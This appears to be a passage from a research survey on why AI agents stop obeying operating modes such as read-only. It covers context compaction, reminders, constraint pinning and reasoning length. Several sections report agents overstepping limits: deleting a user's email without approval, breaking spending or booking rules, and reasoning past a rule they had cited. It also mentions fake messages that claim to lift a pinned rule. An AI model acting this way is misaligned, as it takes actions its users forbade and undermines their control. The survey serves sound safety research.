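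The average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%, but no other model lost more than four percentage points. However, these conversations were short. For the four models with reported figures, the input and output at turn 12 totaled fewer than 2,000 tokens, whereas Gamage's trials reached about 35,000.

The evidence from longer conversations is mixed. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, scores fell between turn 20 and turn 50 from 92.5% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 47.5% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a separate check of the six models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance with rules about numbers, format and logic was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each of these percentages is based on 72 answers, so the difference between turns 12 and 50 is three answers. GPT-5.4 showed no overall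 decline in this check.

In most failures in the main test, the model could still state the rule when asked, so it could still retrieve it. However, a direct question may draw the model's attention to the rule when an ordinary request would not.

### Rules about actions

Operating modes are more like rules about actions than rules about bullet points. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces, with limits on what they could do without permission. For example, an agent could prepare to return a production system to an earlier version, but needed the release owner's approval to do it. The tool for the restricted action became available partway through the task.

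The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the rules stayed in the context, the agents never broke them in 250 runs across ten kinds of task, even under pressure to finish. In a separate experiment with six other kinds of task, they broke the rules in 9.33% of 300 runs, with the rules still in the context and a forbidden action available.

These results are encouraging and much better than Mistral Large 3's record with bullet points. But Ying and colleagues did not vary the length of the context while keeping the rules in it, so their results don't show whether obedience would decline in a longer session. *Governance Decay* (2026) also studies rules about tool calls, such as limits on whom an agent may email, but it mainly compares sessions that keep the rule in full with sessions that summarize it.

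*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle, a task where a decline in obedience to instructions would matter a great deal. A session can run for hundreds of steps. By the time the arm gets near the obstacle, the context contains tens of thousands of tokens, with the safety rule near the beginning. The paper argues that a stronger model doesn't remove the problem, and its system keeps the obstacle's position outside the context.

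### Restating the rule

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance falls to 50%, which means at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. Gamage says in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no trial that tested it. The intervals are also too long for an operating mode, where an error rate approaching 50% would be unacceptable.

Reminders worked moderately well in other researchers' tests. Repeating the system prompt helped LLaMA2-chat-70B, and Dongre and colleagues found that two reminders of the goal reduced average divergence in the customer simulations by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting test, reminders lowered the estimated level of drift for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it slightly for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

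Reminders alone recovered only part of the lost compliance. Zhu and Yuan restated the rule at turn 12, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 54.0% to 65.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88.0% to 92.0%. They raised the rates further, to 78.4% and 96.0%, by putting the rule before every turn, rewriting it as a condition that could be checked, and letting the model try again if its answer failed the check.

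A harness can also store standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. REA, a system presented in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a small classifier to detect user messages that set a lasting rule, such as a word limit for all future answers. It places these messages at the start of every later prompt. REA includes each of the other exchanges in full, includes it with the model's reply compressed, or leaves it out, depending on how relevant it is to the current request.

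On a test of persistent instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 5.76 with its full history and 8.18 with REA, which selects history by relevance and stores instructions separately. Without the separate store, the score fell to 1.95. A standing rule often has nothing to do with the topic of the latest request, so a search by topic misses it. For example, such a search could easily miss "Read-only until I say otherwise" when the user asks about invoices.

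In the REA experiments with the instruction store in place, discarding all the model's earlier replies gave a score of 7.89, while keeping them all gave 6.63. The difference is consistent with copying, but dilution could also explain it, because removing the replies shortens the context. Hong and colleagues tested only models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

Restating a rule can do harm once the rule has changed. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 cases in which the user had withdrawn or revised a rule. The models followed the old rule in one case when they had only the conversation, in 26 when the harness kept inserting the old rule, and in none when it inserted the revised rule instead. A harness that repeats "you are in read-only mode" must therefore update its reminder as soon as the user switches modes. REA, as Hong and colleagues describe it, adds instructions to its store but never deletes them,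 so after a switch to agent mode the old read-only instruction would still appear at the start of every prompt.

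## When a summary drops the mode

In most of the experiments on weakening, the rule was still somewhere in the context. Compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary, can remove the rule if the summary doesn't mention the mode.

### How compaction works

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, describe a typical procedure. The harness tracks the length of the context as the session goes on. When the length reaches a set limit, the harness asks the model to summarize its progress, its key observations and possible next steps. It then builds a new context:

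new context = I + m + the last k steps,

where I is the system prompt and the original task, m is the summary, and a step is one action with its result. The agent carries on until this context fills up too. The next summary then covers the previous summary and everything since.

Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the open-source coding agent OpenCode keeps the system prompt but not the original task. A mode stated in the system prompt survives whether or not the harness also keeps the task, but one that the user typed halfway through a session usually survives only if the summary repeats it.

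A deleted mode instruction is a different problem from one that has lost influence. In most of the failures that Zhu and Yuan recorded, the model could still state the rule it had broken. If a summary had dropped the rule, the model would also fail a recall probe. Split-softmax would not help, because it raises the share of attention given to the mode text, and that text is gone. The model also gets no sign that anything is missing, because a summary that omits a restriction looks just like the summary of a session that never had one.

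### The billing session after compaction

Suppose that in the invented billing session, the agent responds to "good, carry on" by checking several years of invoices for the same mistake. It stays within read-only mode, but the query results fill the context window. The harness asks for a summary, and the model writes:

- Goal: find out why some invoices leave out orders, and deal with the cause.
- Found: line 88 of `invoices.py` keeps orders dated `< month_end`, so orders placed on the last day of a month drop out.
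- User's response: approved, carry on.
- Next step: change `<` to `<=` on line 88.

The summary describes the bug accurately, but it omits the read-only rule and turns a proposed repair into the next step. An agent that now edits line 88 is following the instructions in its context. In the classification of mode errors given earlier, the mode is lost. The harness still stores "read-only", so it could block the edit, but that value isn't in the model's context.

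Real summaries also turn suggestions into instructions. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with the summary prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The agent worked on tasks in simulated apps. About 68% of the entries under "Open TODOs" had no source in the tool results or the previous summary. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific summary entry, and in 15 of these the summary had changed the meaning of a constraint.

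In one task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no".

Min and Chen triggered compaction at 4,096 tokens in these tasks, far below the limits of real products, and the 35 failures came from ten scenarios. Their results show how a summary can mislead an agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

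### The inbox incident

The best-known case of an agent apparently losing a restriction to compaction involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. Yue had connected OpenClaw, running on her Mac mini, to her email. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her instruction set up an ask-before-acting mode that existed only in the conversation.

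The arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue writes that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting email. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it three times in three minutes to stop, while it kept issuing commands to clear old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

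Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that she lost her entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, but that summary is marked as AI-generated. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

The explanation comes from Yue herself, and the AI Incident Database entry attributing it to her relies on a single news report. Yue also left part of the cause open. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, when another user suggested that the agent had been following instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something.

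Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when she told it to, since she sent those messages after the deletions had begun. The harness may not have passed them on while commands were running, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

### Repeating the incident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked for suggested deletions and told the agent not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with a summary prompt that OpenClaw has used. The user then sent only neutral messages such as "Keep going."

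The researchers ran 20 sessions up to the compaction and continued each one five times, with differently worded messages. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. The summary had kept the restriction in 25 continuations, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

In a second set of 100 continuations from the same summaries, the user's first message restated the restriction, and deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore accounts for much of the harm, but perhaps not all. One summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and restating the restriction did not correct that change. In one continuation with the reminder, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

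This makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. The experiment used only one model, which may not be the one she used. The 100 continuations also came from only 20 summaries, so they are not independent.

### How often a rule survives

Wang and colleagues also measured how often summaries keep "side constraints", which they define as user instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force for the session. These include modes set in conversation and preferences such as using metric units. The researchers added one of 15 such constraints to the first user message of a long history, had a summarizer compact the history, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the summary still stated the constraint. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the constraints.

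The average is the mean of 24 results, from eight methods in three settings, and they range from 0% to 98%. The method that kept only the last five turns and the one that deleted individual tokens preserved almost nothing. Without those two methods, the average is 23%.

The choice of summary prompt made a large difference. The general prompt in the table comes from Anthropic's developer documentation and asks for the state of the task, next steps and lessons learned. The other prompt, from the agent framework Pi, has a section for constraints and preferences.

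| Model writing the summary | Kind of history | Survival with general prompt | Survival with constraints section |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Tool use | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Research | 8.4% | 19.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Chat | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Tool use | 53.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Research | 26.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Chat | 28.3% | 6.7% |

A constraints section helped in both kinds of agent work but not in chat. Each chat history for gpt-oss-120b combined about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first one could easily have looked out of date, even though it began with "For the rest of this session".

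Constraints near the end of the history survived summarization more often. With the constraints section, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of those at the start of a tool-use history, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. A read-only setting from the beginning of a long investigation is therefore in the position where constraints were lost most often.

Salle and colleagues tested larger models on long tasks in OpenCode. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a command-line program from a copy it can run but not read. The first user message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Under OpenCode's summary prompt, the summary should include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

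Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule rarely reappears once it has been dropped. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude and so dominate the later averages.

GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude never did. Newer models have since replaced all three models, so these figures are mainly useful as evidence that the choice of model matters.

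Summaries of real sessions kept much more. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions in which people had worked with Claude Code and extracted 269 constraints that still applied when the harness compacted the context. The resulting summaries preserved 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. When a different model judged the summaries, the overall loss rose from 19% to 24.5%, but requirements about what to build were still lost least often.

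Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries mostly keep what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it mustn't touch. The agent can also recover many requirements by reading the files it has written, but a restriction typed into the conversation, such as "read-only until I say otherwise", may exist nowhere else and so is more easily lost.

The figures of 17% and 81% conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of constraints. Wang and colleagues put arbitrary constraints at the start of histories that mostly had nothing to do with them. In the real sessions, the people directing the current task set the constraints, and most concerned the work itself. The loss of over a third of "leave this alone" instructions is probably the most relevant figure for modes, though it describes a single compaction in a small sample.

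### What agents do without the rule

A missing rule does no harm if the agent never has a reason to break it. In *Governance Decay*, by Shiyang Chen, every test session begins with a rule, continues with unrelated work, and ends with a request that the agent can only fulfill by breaking the rule. For example, the rule might forbid emailing people outside the company, and the user might then ask the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's final tool call.

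With the full history in the context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After the history was compacted once, they broke one in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. When the session had never contained a rule, the models did what the rule would have forbidden in an average of 47% of sessions.

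The experiment has 1,323 sessions across seven conditions, including attacks and defenses. The main comparison uses only 189 sessions with the full history and 189 with a summary, or 27 of each per model. A repetition with five of the models and twice as many sessions per model found an increase of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these sessions included an attacker who tried to remove the rule. In a separate check of 81 sessions with ordinary compaction, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

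An experiment with GLM-5.1 helps rule out weakening as the cause. The model broke no rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke them in 60% of sessions when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when the same summary included the rule. But 5,900 tokens is a short history for an agent, so weakening could still matter in longer sessions.

Wang and colleagues compared weakening in a long context with loss through compaction, using longer histories and six constraints and letting gpt-oss-120b respond freely or call tools. When the model had never received the constraint, it complied 28% of the time by chance. With the constraint at the start of the full history, it complied 73% of the time. Compliance fell to 32% after compaction, but rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the constraint after the summary, which was better than not compacting at all. The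 long context therefore weakened the constraint somewhat, and compaction removed nearly all of its remaining effect.

### The summarizer and the agent

One model can write the summary while another continues the task. *Governance Decay* tested every combination of three models, with 15 sessions for each. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
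|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke few rules when working from its own summaries but more than half when working from DeepSeek's or Claude's. Its good record in the main experiment therefore came from writing summaries that retained the rules, not from caution as an agent. A test of instruction-following alone would miss this.

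Once a summary has dropped the rule, whether the agent breaks it depends partly on the agent's own tendencies. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 sessions (93%) and Claude in 5 (33%). Chen therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the summarizer, not the agent, drives the failure.

### Which rules are most at risk

Five of the nine rules in *Governance Decay* were company policies that no model could guess, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four matched general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 percentage points and violations of the safety norms by only 6. Models learn in training to refuse many unsafe requests, so they can often behave well without the rule.

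As with a company policy, an agent can't infer its operating mode from the task alone. Editing `invoices.py` is ordinary work for a coding agent, and nothing in the file shows that the session is read-only. Training can make an agent reluctant to delete a production database in any mode, but the agent can't learn from training which mode the user has chosen.

The channel that delivered the rule mattered just as much. Chen tested three models with the same company policies placed in different channels. Compaction didn't raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, but raised it by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Rules in the system message were unaffected because the harness in these tests kept that message and summarized the rest. The result doesn't show that models follow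 system messages more closely, and it would not carry over to a harness that summarized those too.

### Tight summaries and rare opportunities

The experiments in *Governance Decay* probably exaggerate the risk of a single compaction, because Chen deliberately set tight limits on summary length. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few developers would run a coding agent on a 15-word summary. However, the summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests typically ran to several hundred tokens and still lost most constraints.

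In *Governance Decay*, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds of it. An agent working for several hours could easily go through four rounds.

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in tasks that weren't designed to tempt the agent, and found much weaker evidence. In ProgramBench, they checked each rule after each compaction, leaving out runs in which the agent had already broken a rule. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 rules that the latest summary had omitted (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 that it had kept (0.3%). In the Claude Code sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 omitted constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). The rate was higher for omitted rules in both cases, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance.

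In 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction, typically within about 30 steps. Compaction therefore did not cause most of its violations.

The studies differ mainly in how often agents had occasion to break an omitted constraint. Chen's agents always received a forbidden request, while half of the constraints omitted in the Claude Code sessions never came up again. A read-only debugging session is closer to Chen's design, because finding the bug gives the agent a reason to edit. A ban on touching an unrelated folder is closer to the constraints that never came up again, so losing it may have no consequences.

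### Keeping the rule out of the summary

Since the summary is unreliable, *Governance Decay* proposes storing the rule separately, a method called "constraint pinning". The harness leaves the rule out of the material to be summarized, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains it. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction.

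Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Chen also gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The models completed 99% of these requests when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the full history.

To pin a mode, the harness must first identify it. This is easy when the user chooses the mode from a menu, because the harness already stores that choice. It is harder when the user sets the mode in conversation, because something has to distinguish a standing rule, such as "don't change anything until I say so", from a one-time instruction, such as "don't run the tests this time".

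Wang and colleagues built a tool to preserve constraints through summarization. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any lasting constraints to a register, which the harness puts after the summary. Between 90% and 95% of constraints survived, depending on the setting, compared with at most 38% on chat histories when the researchers only told the summarizer to preserve them. The tool was least reliable with rules about actions, catching 88% of them on average, and most operating modes are rules of that kind.

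A pinned rule can also remain after it stops applying, like the outdated reminders in Zhu and Yuan's test. The register Wang and colleagues describe only gains constraints, and Chen's rules never changed during a session. A pinned rule is also only text, so a later message that falsely claims to lift it may persuade the model.

Jiang and colleagues take a different approach and train the model to write better summaries. They compare the agent's choices after compaction with those it would have made with the full history, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

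D(choices given the new context ‖ choices given the full history),

and reward summaries that keep it small. In principle, this suits operating modes well. If a summary dropped read-only mode and the agent then moved to edit a file it would otherwise have left alone, the divergence would be large. But the penalty applies only if such a moment occurs before the next compaction. The reported gains, of 4.6 percentage points on a search benchmark and 4.3 on a coding benchmark, concern success at the task and not whether rules survive.

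### Whether harnesses restate the mode

A harness that stores the mode could restate it after each compaction. None of these studies shows which commercial harnesses do this, and the closest evidence is about the instructions in their summarization prompts.

Min and Chen collected 29 summary prompts from agent systems in October 2026. By their classification, 18 contain an instruction to include the user's goals or constraints, two contain a weaker version, and nine contain neither. The prompts from Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode are among the 18. A prompt that covers only the user's goals would also count toward the 18. The survey doesn't include Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't published its summary prompt.

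OpenClaw's current prompt requires the summary to have a section called "Constraints/Rules". The harness also copies the user's latest unresolved request into the summary word for word. Yue's restriction was part of her original message, so this would have preserved it as long as that message remained her latest request. After another request, the restriction would have depended on the summarizer. OpenClaw then checks that the summary has all the required headings, but a summary can pass this check with rules missing.

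A rule that survives in a summary may also lose some of its authority. According to Min and Chen, the harness of Hermes Agent, another open-source assistant, begins each summary with a notice that the text is background, not instructions to follow. This is a sensible precaution against invented next steps like the one in the billing session. But if read-only mode appears only in the summary, the notice applies to that rule too, so the agent isn't supposed to treat it as an active instruction.

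Asking for constraints in the summary is a poor substitute for restating the mode. OpenCode's prompt asks for them, but its summaries still lost about one rule in three at the first compaction. A developer can check what a particular harness does by forcing a compaction in plan mode and reading its next request to the model.

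## Whether longer reasoning helps or hurts

Even when the mode text survives compaction, text that the model writes itself can reduce its influence. Many agents run on reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering or making a tool call. This reasoning can add thousands of tokens to the context.

Reasoning could help or hurt at step 9 of the billing session. After the user says "good, carry on", the model might write "the session is read-only, so I should only describe the fix", which restates the rule just before the action. Or it might write 3,000 tokens about month-end dates and conclude that the user has approved the repair and that it changes only one character. This puts a lot of text between the rule and the action and gives the model a justification for an exception.

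An agent can reason before every tool call. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, calls this interleaved thinking, in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and reasons again. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the context improved results on agent benchmarks. It can help or hurt an agent's ability to follow its mode, because later steps may rely on a correct note that the session is read-only or on a mistaken conclusion that the user has approved an edit.

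### Early evidence of harm

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran models twice on the same prompts. In one run the model answered directly, and in the other it first had to think step by step about the constraints. The prompts came from two tests. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with rules that depend on each other.

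Reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in all of them on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Models trained to reason lost much less; Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its built-in reasoning and 90.2% with it. The largest drops came from telling models without such training to reason, which is not how current agents work.

Li and colleagues read through the answers and found that reasoning helped with formats such as valid JSON. It hurt when the model focused on content and neglected a simple limit, or added something useful that broke a rule, such as a translation in an answer that had to be in one language. An agent makes a similar mistake when it fixes a bug it was only asked to find.

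They also measured how much attention the answer paid to the words that stated the rules. If C is the set of those tokens in the prompt, the constraint attention at layer l, when the model writes token t, is

α(l,t) = (1/|C|) × Σ a(j,l,t), summed over every token j in C,

where a(j,l,t) is the weight on token j, averaged over the attention heads. The researchers averaged this over the answer and compared the two runs. Attention to the rules was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell further in cases where reasoning had hurt compliance.

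This fits the attention-dilution explanation for why instructions weaken. But any extra text tends to lower this average, whether or not it causes violations. The difference between cases where reasoning helped and cases where it hurt is better evidence, although some of the published examples come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues tried four remedies. Adding worked examples to the prompt often made results worse. Having the model check and revise its answer helped most models on IFEval but hurt most on ComplexBench. Letting the model decide whether to reason worked better on ComplexBench than on IFEval. The most consistent remedy was a separate classifier that predicted when reasoning would help. It raised Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval, still below its score without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning is a poor option for an agent that needs it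 to do the task.

### Whether length is the problem

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 math problems, each with one to three rules about the answer's form. The best model, Qwen3 14B, followed every rule in 50.7% of its answers. In the three models whose reasoning length was analyzed, compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer. However, models also followed the rules less often on harder problems, which probably take more reasoning, so this pattern alone doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers compliance.

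Two experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters tested length more directly. In the first, the researchers inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer rules it followed. In the second, they trained the model further with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed every rule in 19.1% of answers and averaged 28.7% on math tests. With a limit of about 8,000, it followed every rule in 14.3% of answers and averaged 39.8% on the math tests.

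Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance (coefficients ranged from −0.18 to 0.15). They compared each answer with the same model's direct answer to the same prompt, which removes much of the influence of difficulty. This suggests that difficulty explains part of the pattern Fu and colleagues found, though the "Wait" experiment still suggests that length has some effect in a very small model.

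Fu and colleagues also restated the rules at the end of the reasoning. This raised the share of Qwen3 32B's answers that followed every rule from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. A harness could similarly restate the operating mode just before a tool call, although the harm to the agent's work might differ.

### Newer results

All of those models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model followed every rule by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

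Thinking improved compliance by 5.3 points on rules that require counting or coordinating parts of the answer. It reduced compliance by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, where one stray character is a violation. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the sorting itself partly produced the split. But the split also appeared in four Hunyuan models whose results were not used in the sorting. When the answers with and without thinking were of similar length, the loss on exact-form rules shrank to about 2 points, so much of the harm seems to come from longer answers.

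Read-only mode resembles an exact-form rule only loosely, because obeying the mode depends on choosing the right action, not on controlling every character.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the view that longer reasoning generally hurts. Its conversations contain four to ten user messages and up to three format rules, introduced at different points, and the final answer must satisfy them all. More reasoning helped all three models on which they tested its effect. The table compares these results with earlier ones. The tests and scoring methods differ, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

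| Source | Model | Change in reasoning | Score with less | Score with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Prompt asks for it | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Built-in, off to on | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Senthil Kumar | Qwen3 32B | Built-in, off to on | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Senthil Kumar | Hunyuan 4B | Built-in, off to on | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5 27B | Built-in, off to on | 22.3% | 37.6% |
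| Xu and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B | Low to high effort | 12.7% | 23.1% |

Thinking lengthened the Qwen3.5 models' responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, so putting several thousand tokens between a rule and the answer doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to follow the rule. One possible reason for the gains is that these tasks reward planning. For example, some rules require a keyword at an exact position, and the answer often has to satisfy several rules at once. Newer training may also contribute, but it can't fully explain the gains, because GPT-OSS 120B dates from 2025.

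*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that when prompts had more than 15 constraints, compliance dropped more sharply in reasoning models such as Qwen3 than in other models. This compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. An operating mode usually has only one rule or a few, and planning may help a model less with so few to coordinate.

### From answers to actions

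Most of these tests concern the form of an answer, such as its length or punctuation, not whether an agent has permission to act. *CCTU* (2026) comes closer because it tests tool use under constraints such as limits on the number of calls. Turning on thinking changed which limits the models broke but didn't consistently improve overall performance. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 followed its limits for specific tools better but exceeded the limit on total calls much more often. *CCTU* suggests that extra deliberation led to more exploratory calls.

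*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also found that at higher reasoning effort, agents could spend less of their reasoning drawing conclusions from what they already knew and more on retrieving information, interpreting results and verifying their work. More reading is harmless in a read-only session, but verifying a suspected bug might mean running a build, which Snowflake's plan mode forbids. Higher effort could therefore give an agent more opportunities for a mode error.

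*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests how agents handle permission when they arrange care for patients, whose consent they sometimes need. Runs that achieved everything required averaged 80 steps if they broke a rule and 56 if they didn't. The gap was only six steps between runs of the same model on the same case, so much of the overall difference comes from which models and cases are involved. The agents read the consent guide in 76% of runs, but often broke its rules even then. Step counts don't measure the length of the reasoning, and a run may be long because the case is difficult.

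### When the reasoning breaks the rule but the action doesn't

A single count of "reasoning failures" would hide important differences between them. In the most harmless case, the agent in the billing session drafts a new line 88 in its reasoning but only proposes the change to the user. This obeys read-only mode, because the mode restricts tool calls.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow instructions about their reasoning. Six open-weight models answered 300 questions with rules such as "reason only in French" or "use no commas". On average, the models followed a rule 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning, compared with 57.3% when it applied to the answer. None of them ever followed the rule to reason entirely in capital letters. Training GPT-OSS 20B on corrected reasoning raised how often its reasoning followed the rules from 11% to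 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

Kwon and colleagues did not test agents, so these low scores are not evidence that agents break their modes. They do suggest that a developer can't count on an instruction such as "begin your reasoning by stating the mode". A monitor that treats every drafted edit as a violation would also raise false alarms. But with interleaved thinking, a draft stays in the context and might make a later edit more likely.

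### When the reasoning never mentions the rule

An agent might instead reason only about dates and then edit line 88. The mode may have had too little influence on that edit, and the natural remedy is to restate the mode just before the action. But the mode's absence from the visible reasoning is only weak evidence that it had lost its influence.

A model may also consider a rule early in its reasoning and not return to it. Senthil Kumar used a model trained for search to find the passage of reasoning most relevant to each rule. In roughly half the cases, that passage was in the first third of the reasoning. An agent could similarly note at the start that the session is read-only, then write at length about the bug without mentioning the mode again.

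Mentioning the rule does not ensure compliance, however. The relevance of the best passage had almost no correlation with compliance for rules about counting and coordination (about 0.02), and a slightly negative correlation for exact-form rules.

### When the reasoning cites the rule and argues past it

The third possibility is that the agent writes "this session is read-only, but the user clearly wants the invoices fixed" and makes the edit. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 open models in 97 simulated workplace scenarios. In each, the agent could finish the task only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that lacked a second signature. In some runs, the harness also told the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

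This pressure raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. Another model examined a sample of the violations that occurred only under pressure. In 87 of the 98 sampled cases where the rule was in a document, the agent wrote the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Across the whole sample, the most common justification was the user's goal, which appeared in 83% of violations.

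One agent, running on Gemma 4 12B, noted that a special payment route was for re-sending payments the bank had returned, then used it for a payment that was missing a signature. Without the pressure, the same models stopped on the same tasks, and 88% of those runs also cited the rule or the missing approval. It would therefore be hard to tell obedience from an approaching violation with a monitor that only checks whether the reasoning mentions the mode.

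Such arguments can develop gradually. In a case study from *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. The fastest train it found would arrive five hours late, so it tried alternatives before booking a flight. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) presents the same case and quotes the agent describing the flight "as an exception". When the request didn't stress urgency, the agent refused. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how an agent can use failed attempts to justify breaking a rule. An agent whose edits keep failing could reason similarly.

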